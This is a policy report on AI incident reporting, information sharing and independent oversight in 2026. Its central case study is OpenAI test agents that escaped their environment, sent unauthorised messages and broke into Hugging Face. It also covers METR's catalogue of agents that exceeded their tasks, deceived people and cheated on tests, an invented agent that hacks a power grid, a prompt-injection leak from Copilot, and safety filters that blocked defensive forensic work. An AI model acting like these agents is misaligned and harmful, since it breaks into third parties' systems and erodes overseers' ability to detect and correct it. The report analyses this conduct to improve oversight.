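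In the first of two stages, Gold Eagle takes in reports of software flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements then go to VINCE, an older platform where the people who found a flaw, the software's makers and neutral coordinators discuss how to repair and disclose it. VINCE belongs to a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such disclosures since 1988, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) reports that CISA launched the first-stage software in August and intends it to supplement what companies already do.

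It is hard to judge who is involved because the White House declined to name the companies, calling them "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies". Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said developers of open-source AI models were included, but he did not say which. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers with little time or money, so receiving reports of confirmed flaws faster could make things worse for them unless someone also helps with the repairs.

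As soon as Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner objected that its voluntary design would put the banking system and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

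### What earlier sharing centres achieved

Gold Eagle resembles the information sharing and analysis centres that American industries began to set up after a presidential directive in 1998. Banks, electricity companies and hospitals each have one. Members send in signs of attack, such as the address of a hostile server, and the centre warns the other members. In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share such data with each other or with the government.

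The case for these arrangements rests largely on examples. The law firm Wiley, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), says the 2015 law enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that broke into US telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI contained the hackers in the US and passed information to 80 other countries whose networks were also targets. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how the response would have gone without the law, and Wiley was arguing for its renewal.

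The government's own automated channel has a worse record. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators passing through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing. So a voluntary scheme can appear to work well while depending on a single large member. Gold Eagle could have the same weakness if most of its findings come from two or three labs, and outsiders would not know, because its participants' identities are secret.

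### What the law requires labs to report

A lab that stays out of every voluntary scheme may still have to report serious incidents. The table compares the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models with the laws of California and New York. The EU's AI Act sets out the basic duty to report. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts with input from labs and others, sets specific deadlines.

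| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | A critical safety incident: death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a "catastrophic risk", or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | A critical safety incident, with the same definition of catastrophic risk as California |
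| Deadline | In the Act, "without undue delay"; in the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or another authority in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
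| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials may pass them to other parts of government | State freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The December 2025 version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a March 2026 amendment brought the two laws closer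 together but kept New York's shorter deadline.

In an invented case, a lab sells a model in the United States and Europe. On Monday 1 March 2027, an agent running on the model ignores its customer's instructions and breaks into the control system of an electricity company that serves one town in Spain and another in New York State. Both towns lose power for nine hours. The repairs cost $20 million, but nobody is hurt. The lab has good reason to suspect its agent on Wednesday 3 March and confirms this on Monday 8 March.

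Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the lab becomes aware that its model was probably involved, which is 3 March. The lab has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It could reasonably argue that a nine-hour blackout is reversible, in which case the five-day deadline would apply and its first report would be due on 8 March.

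California would probably receive no report, because nobody died or was injured, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive the lab. If New York's definition of a critical safety incident follows California's closely, New York would receive none either. In that case, if an agent blacked out a town in New York, only European regulators would have a right to hear about it.

Now suppose a patient in the American town dies because a home ventilator loses power. Both state laws would apply, because loss of control of a model caused the death. New York's report would be due on 11 March, 72 hours after the lab confirmed what had happened. California's would be due on 23 March if confirmation counts as discovery, or 18 March if the earlier suspicion does. None of these duties requires the lab to tell the electricity company, although other laws or a contract might.

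A deadline that starts only when a company makes its own determination also gives the company a reason to investigate slowly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, admitted it should have been much faster. He also said that some governments want a thorough analysis, while others want to be told as soon as the company knows.

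Governments can get both early notice and a full account of an incident if they ask for two reports. In New York, the first report needs only the incident's date, why it qualifies for reporting, a short plain description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A lab can file this within 72 hours without knowing the root cause, which weakens the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about short deadlines. The EU code asks for a brief initial report, updates while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

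California also collects some information before anything goes wrong. According to the bill's digest, available from Sidley, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments they make for models they use internally. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in both states, so a researcher who notices one doesn't have to wait for the lab to report it.

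New York's new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This could eventually leave labs with one fewer report to file in the United States, but no current federal incident law could serve this purpose.

### How aviation learns from near misses

If the agent had entered the control system and left without causing a blackout, neither state would require a report, although the lesson would be almost the same. Aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had an internal reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but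 it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to close this gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but it is run by the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and no interest in doing so. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before a report enters the public database.

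Two protections encourage people to report. The FAA may not use a report to penalise the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

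NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports. NASA uses them to alert the FAA, airports and manufacturers to specific hazards, such as a confusing chart or a badly marked runway, and researchers use them to study how errors happen. Nobody can say how many accidents this has prevented, because airliners, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The number of reports about a hazard also doesn't show how common it is, since people choose what to report and some file mainly to protect their licence.

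A reporting system for AI similar to aviation's would need a body that labs trust and that cannot fine them. It might also work better with reports from individual employees than from companies, because lawyers will probably review a lab's official report, while a pilot can describe a mistake without asking the airline's lawyers.

### Singapore's proposed pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, cited aviation when he proposed an AI incident reporting pilot at the leaders' meeting on 28 October. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he suggested that interested countries first agree on common incident categories and what information to share about each, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely.

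Most existing reporting duties apply to developers. Wong pointed out that governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures and near misses, which may not trigger any reporting requirement. For example, a hospital might notice an AI agent trying to open records it had no permission to see. The model's developer might never find out, and another hospital with the same software would have no warning.

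Despite its name, the pilot would mostly be information sharing by the FMF's definitions, because it would be voluntary, include near misses and let information flow in several directions. This could help persuade companies to take part, provided that governments don't use what they learn to punish them. Wong also wants to build on earlier efforts. One candidate is the common reporting framework described in *AI risks and incidents*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The framework aims to align terminology between countries.

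No list of participants, agreed categories or start date appears to have followed by early December. Singapore had taken related steps before Wong spoke. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reported on 6 October that the government was examining whether it could also use its existing channels for cyber incidents to identify those involving AI. Later that month Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that includes technical exchanges on incident response. OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline and said it was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

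### Barriers to sharing, and ways round them

Congress has done more to address liability than any other barrier to sharing. A company that warns others about a flaw creates a record that someone can use against it in court. The 2015 sharing law protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims. It also exempts the shared information from public records requests, according to Mollenkamp in *Lawmakers sound alarm over lapsed cybersecurity law*. Under the law, giving a document to the government does not waive a company's legal privilege.

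The protection is temporary. The law lapsed in October 2025 and again early in 2026, and Congress has extended it only through 11 December 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a longer renewal over concerns about free speech. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes a provision in the House's defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. The Senate had not begun debating its own version when 35 business associations wrote in support of the extension on 1 November.

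In a letter reported by Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), several business associations wrote that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the law. Yet Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the first lapse seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing. Both claims may be right, since companies might keep sharing for a few weeks if they expect Congress to restore the protection, but would probably be more careful if it ended permanently.

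Even a permanent law would cover only signs of cyberattacks and defences against them. A jailbreak that turns a model into a hacking tool might qualify, but a finding that a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus almost certainly would not. Congress would have to extend the protection to such findings explicitly.

Because safety information can include trade secrets, exchanges need limits on who sees it and how they use it. The FMF, for example, lists permitted uses. Gold Eagle relies on the Carnegie Mellon institute behind VINCE as a trusted custodian, because the institute must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private industry. But in July the government had published no rules on how it would protect what companies submit to Gold Eagle itself. In September, Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* still advised companies to consider how the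 scheme would handle liability and confidentiality. California officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before they pass a report on, according to the statute's text on CounselStack, but companies cannot veto the decision.

Classification mostly stops information from travelling in the other direction, from governments to labs. Hersman recommends declassified summaries, and an agency could also disclose a flaw without the intelligence behind it. The maker of a control system needs to know which line of code to repair, but not which foreign spy service was exploiting it. This works less well for threats to the labs themselves, because a company that doesn't know who is trying to steal its model will struggle to decide how much security it needs.

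Fear of penalties is the hardest barrier to remove, because regulators need penalties to make labs report. Singapore has been cautious for this reason. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that a rigid requirement that labs give access to their models could lead companies to limit their cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*. A regulator could adopt a compromise based on aviation, promising not to fine a lab for an unintended near miss that it reports within ten days, while keeping full penalties for concealment and for incidents in which people are hurt. A lab that repeatedly had the same near miss would lose the protection.

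Most of these protections also keep information from the public. California's exemption from public records requests may make labs more candid with officials, but it prevents journalists and nonprofits from reading the reports. The state partly remedies this with an annual report to the legislature on the incidents its emergency office has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

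## What can civil society check, and on what terms?

Most of these reports and exchanges are closed to the public, so organisations outside government and the labs rely heavily on what a lab chooses to show them. How much they need to see depends on what they are trying to do.

### Testing, investigating, recording and representing

| Role | Access it needs | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | The model, ideally before release and without its safeguards | The lab |
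| Investigating incidents | Logs, the agents' recorded reasoning, interviews with staff, the models involved | The lab, and the victim for its own logs |
| Keeping public records | Detailed accounts of incidents from many sources | Labs and governments can withhold details, but cannot stop a database from using news reports |
| Speaking for affected people | Published evidence and a hearing | Legislators and officials, who decide whom to hear |

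Testers also need secrecy, because a lab that saw the test questions could train its model to do well on them, and the results would then mean little. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Google's researchers expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies.

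Record keepers can start without anyone's permission, but they rarely get the most useful details. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public records usually lack sensitive data such as an agent's reasoning. In one of its examples, testers hid instructions in an email and got Microsoft's Copilot assistant to reveal a user's private information. A newspaper can report that this happened, but an engineer who wants to prevent it needs to know what the agent read and how it interpreted the text. In the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, the entry on the break-ins of summer 2026, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), is mostly a short AI-generated summary.

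Civil society groups need the least from labs when they speak for affected people. In June 2026 Sarah Myers West told the Senate Banking Committee about the risks the AI industry poses to the economy and the public, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). She needed a place at the hearing but no access to a model. The public-interest groups that the Super Intelligence Force is supposed to consult are in a similar position.

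### The inquiry of August 2026

The best-documented outside investigation followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the break-in, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. The investigators published their terms along with their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

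The outside reviewers agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit they had about 1,300, covering the vast majority of the agents involved. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

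OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the investigators free credits for its models, and they used about $400,000 worth. They needed the credits because three people could not read over a thousand extremely long transcripts in six days. They left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. (Forlini gives the scope as 7 to 13 July.) It excluded related activity during training since May and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could answer seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. The seventh, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The effectiveness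 of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. For example, it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This gives readers some protection, because the investigators could have refused to make that statement if OpenAI had quietly removed a major finding.

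In the comments on *Brief independent investigation* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, one reader wrote that the report was not independent "in any sense" because OpenAI had far too much control. The reader said that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms, could delete what it disliked, and could leave METR out of the next investigation if it disliked the result, while getting good publicity for allowing an independent inquiry. Another reader thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and objected that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

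Without these terms, however, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts. Forlini found that OpenAI's report was notably less technical than Hugging Face's and left out the prompt that researchers had given the agents. Another LessWrong reader considered the investigators' report limited but much better than a first-party report alone. The investigators' report corrected the usual press account of why the agents attacked, and their complaints about missing data led OpenAI to release more.

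The limited access was worth having because the investigators learned about the agents from it. They learned much less about OpenAI's own conduct, although a company's conduct is what most needs an outside check. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and verifying it was not part of their task.

### Root causes and the count of 44 incidents

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a description of what it considers a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants labs to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. They would try to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the lab's planned fixes would deal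 with the cause.

| What METR thinks a full investigation needs | What its investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| All the models involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
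| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since the role of training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR accepts that narrower investigations can establish basic facts sooner, and the August inquiry was one such investigation. But to prevent another incident, a lab needs to know the root cause, and if outsiders cannot examine the training data, they have to trust the lab's explanation.

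METR has also catalogued 44 incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention, in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR found 18 in its own tests of models that companies had shared and 24 in public documents. Companies disclosed the other two anonymously. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. The list leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour.

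The number does not measure how often agents misbehave. METR's own tests found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and the list includes only the ones METR found most interesting. Comparing labs by their incident counts would also be misleading. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic therefore accounts for nearly half of the entire list, quite possibly because it publishes more. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

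### Evaluators inside the labs

Unlike investigators, who arrive after the damage is done, the evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 would already be inside the labs, with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, talk to staff and examine how a lab uses its models internally.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the lab long before its release. The danger depends partly on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. The Hugging Face incident fits the first two reasons, since it happened during an internal evaluation and OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop it.

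Each lab chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting company, and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. The choice of Accenture is also partly at odds with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on one client, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

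On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish all the relevant information because some is commercially sensitive or would help criminals, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had already reviewed earlier reports without this access, so these reviews alone don't show what the access has added.

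The METR team has six members. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, but he still preferred the arrangement to nothing (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Six people can check a few important claims thoroughly, which is close to what Apollo Research recommends in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under Apollo's proposal, evaluators would try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. Apollo also warns that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the lab's decisions.

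OpenAI took longer, signing agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued the programme falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks only for an external auditor or evaluator, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to the fuller access Altman pledged. Separately, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and reported new weaknesses in October.

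Access to a lab's staff is useful only if they feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with independent safety organisations. Whoever is right, employees would find it easier to talk if the lab told them in writing what they may discuss with an evaluator.

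### Why nobody joined the AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would also collect incidents and share them in a federated record. Eight years later, this has mostly not happened, for reasons McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*.

He says companies avoid recording harm because they fear liability, which also discourages them from warning others about security flaws. Records of harm are especially useful to plaintiffs, who have to prove harm when they sue over a dangerous product. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

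McGregor thinks governments face a political problem in recording harm caused by AI. Officials have collected data on security flaws for decades, and most people accept that this helps both companies and the public. But a government record of harms could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, so they have a reason to oppose it. The US government's recent choices are consistent with this explanation, since it has Gold Eagle for software flaws but no comparable record of AI harms.

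This is the founder's own account, based on years of conversations with researchers and governments, not on a survey of companies that declined to take part. He suggests modest remedies. Governments would start with security incidents and label them clearly as such, and companies would have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without creating new legal risks. The advice to companies could make their products safer, but the lessons would stay inside each company, which is the problem the database was meant to solve.

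### Four tests of independence

Money is the easiest to check. METR relies mainly on donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, about seven times CAISI's annual budget. The $400,000 in credits was small by comparison, though no donor can buy METR access to an unreleased model. Apollo, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work. Payment would let more organisations evaluate models, since few can raise as much as METR, but it works better if the lab cannot stop paying when it dislikes a result.

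Confidentiality restricts evaluators more than funding does. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames and may not use non-public information to comment on labs. METR also asks them to avoid blanket statements, such as that no lab has anything close to a certain capability, except in official communications. Labs would be unlikely to give METR access without such rules. But the rules make METR a poor substitute for groups that represent affected people, because those groups may need to say bluntly that a lab is behaving badly. Such rules could also prevent an evaluator from warning one lab about a weakness it had found at another.

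An evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is also a target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Staff often move between these organisations. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, and McGregor works with AVERI too. Ryan Greenblatt joined the August inquiry as Redwood's chief scientist, and METR now lists him among its staff. People who have worked at a lab know where to look for problems, but they may also have friends there or hope to return. Moves between evaluators are less of a threat to independence from labs, but they mean that a report by two organisations may not reflect two independent opinions.

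Dependence on future access is the hardest of the four to remove. Wijk and colleagues admit that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew a report could discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it confirms part of the critics' case. It would help if a lab had fixed-term agreements with several evaluators, so that it could not punish one until its contract ended.

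### What air-accident investigators can demand

One of the LessWrong critics wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. By law, the board's investigators can enter a crash site without an invitation, inspect related records and facilities, and issue subpoenas. The airline must preserve the wreckage and its records until the board takes custody of them. Under a similar law for AI, OpenAI could still have deactivated the model behind the July attack, but would have had to make it available to investigators.

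Airlines and manufacturers supply engineers to the investigation, because the board lacks their detailed knowledge, and they can propose findings. But the board decides what its report says. It can even publish trade secrets to protect health and safety, normally after the company has had a chance to object. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had the final say over non-public information.

Aviation law also deals with part of McGregor's liability problem by barring the use of the board's report on the cause of a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue, but they need other evidence. The board makes safety recommendations but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The transportation secretary has 90 days to respond to recommendations addressed to the department.

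Illinois's audit requirement is a smaller step towards access by law. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must undergo audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. This makes it harder for developers to refuse an audit altogether, but they still hire the auditor.

The aviation board is a government agency, and few legislatures would give a nonprofit the power to issue subpoenas, so an AI equivalent would probably be a public body that hired groups such as METR for their expertise. It could also publish its factual records, as the aviation board does, which would help databases and public-interest groups that have no access to the labs. AI incidents can be harder to notice than airliner crashes, and OpenAI was slow to discover what its own agents had done. Evaluators would still be needed inside the labs, because an investigation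 can't begin until somebody notices the incident.

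## How well did coordination work in the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal in June, and Anthropic and Google had incidents of their own. Coordination can break down in four ways in such cases:

- **Failure to detect:** nobody notices that something is wrong.
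- **Failure to attribute:** people notice the intrusion but do not know whose model is responsible.
- **Failure to notify:** somebody knows what happened and does not tell the people who need to hear it.
- **Failure to act:** the right people know and still don't do what is needed.

Each needs a different remedy. For example, a reporting deadline does not help when a lab does not know that its agents are attacking anyone.

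### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the accompanying summary *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which was the first public notice of the attack. Credentials are passwords and digital keys that open an account.

| Date | What each party knew | Whom it told |
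|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of OpenAI's July response did not know about the messages |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it | OpenAI's report mentions no outside notice |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had compromised one of its internal services, repaired it and resumed testing | JFrog, which makes the software behind that service, on 6 July |
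| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder and shut it out; OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face told law enforcement, by 16 July at the latest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken in, but not whose they were or which model they used | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the attack but did not suspect its own agents | It contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
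| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network, and it began stopping the tests within six hours, but it saw no link to Hugging Face | OpenAI's report mentions no outside notice |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored; Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation | Each other |
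| 21 July | Both companies knew that they had been investigating the same attack | OpenAI told the public |

The link emerged almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials OpenAI had found, a routine courtesy between companies. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an attacker had stolen them.

Sources disagree about some of the dates. OpenAI's report dates the question it asked Hugging Face as a customer to 17 July, while the programmer Simon Willison's notes on a talk by OpenAI date it to 16 July. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reports that the two companies first communicated on or around 20 July, according to Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other sources. OpenAI's account and Wolf's could both be right if the routine customer query never reached Wolf.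 OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

It is also unclear when Hugging Face noticed the intruder. Its notice, published on a Thursday, put the detection "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

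OpenAI says that it did not know what its agents had done for about nine of the ten days in the headline, and that it told Hugging Face on the day it found out. The delay was therefore a failure to detect and attribute the agents' actions, and a stricter duty to notify would not have shortened it. The headline is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that OpenAI knew and kept quiet.

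### The later corrections

On 21 July, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the two companies' first accounts described materially different ways in. Later reports showed that these were parts of the same intrusion, but another company trying to protect itself that week could not have known this.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answer to confirm that the activity was connected to the attack. OpenAI also described one of the models as "pre-release", then explained on 28 July that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, whose owners it would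 notify directly.

Hugging Face published a longer account on 27 July and corrected it two days later (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The correction clarified that the agents had used an unprotected application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on its platform, and had not hacked Modal itself, as readers might have thought.

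OpenAI gave many more details on 5 August in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, whose organisers had approached it. Fortune (2026) noted that companies typically put such information in a blog post or written report. For the next three weeks, outsiders who wanted a written chronology of events inside OpenAI had to rely on notes such as Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which was based on the video of the talk. On 26 August, the day METR and Redwood published their inquiry, OpenAI disclosed the missed signs of late May.

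Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, made the next correction in September. He found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents had been looking for weaknesses in the network, but they saw no sign that this effort succeeded. OpenAI had reported that an agent used someone's exposed credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers said the probing seemed to go further.

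### Safety filters that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face first tried using commercial frontier models to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. This required submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safety filters blocked because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face complained that the filters blocked its forensic work while no usage policy bound the attacker. The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini.

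Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on its own computers. It finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company. The filters probably delayed the investigation but did not stop it. A company without the staff or hardware to run a large model might have been unable to continue. Tom's Hardware found it ironic that an American company depended on a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American models while Washington was trying to sideline Chinese ones.

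The filters worked as intended, and Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures. A victim who submits attack code looks the same as an attacker who claims to be a victim. A provider can check who is asking, but a company under attack can't wait for that, so the two have to arrange access beforehand. OpenAI already had a programme that gives approved defenders less restricted models, but it admitted Hugging Face only after discovering that its own agents had carried out the attack.

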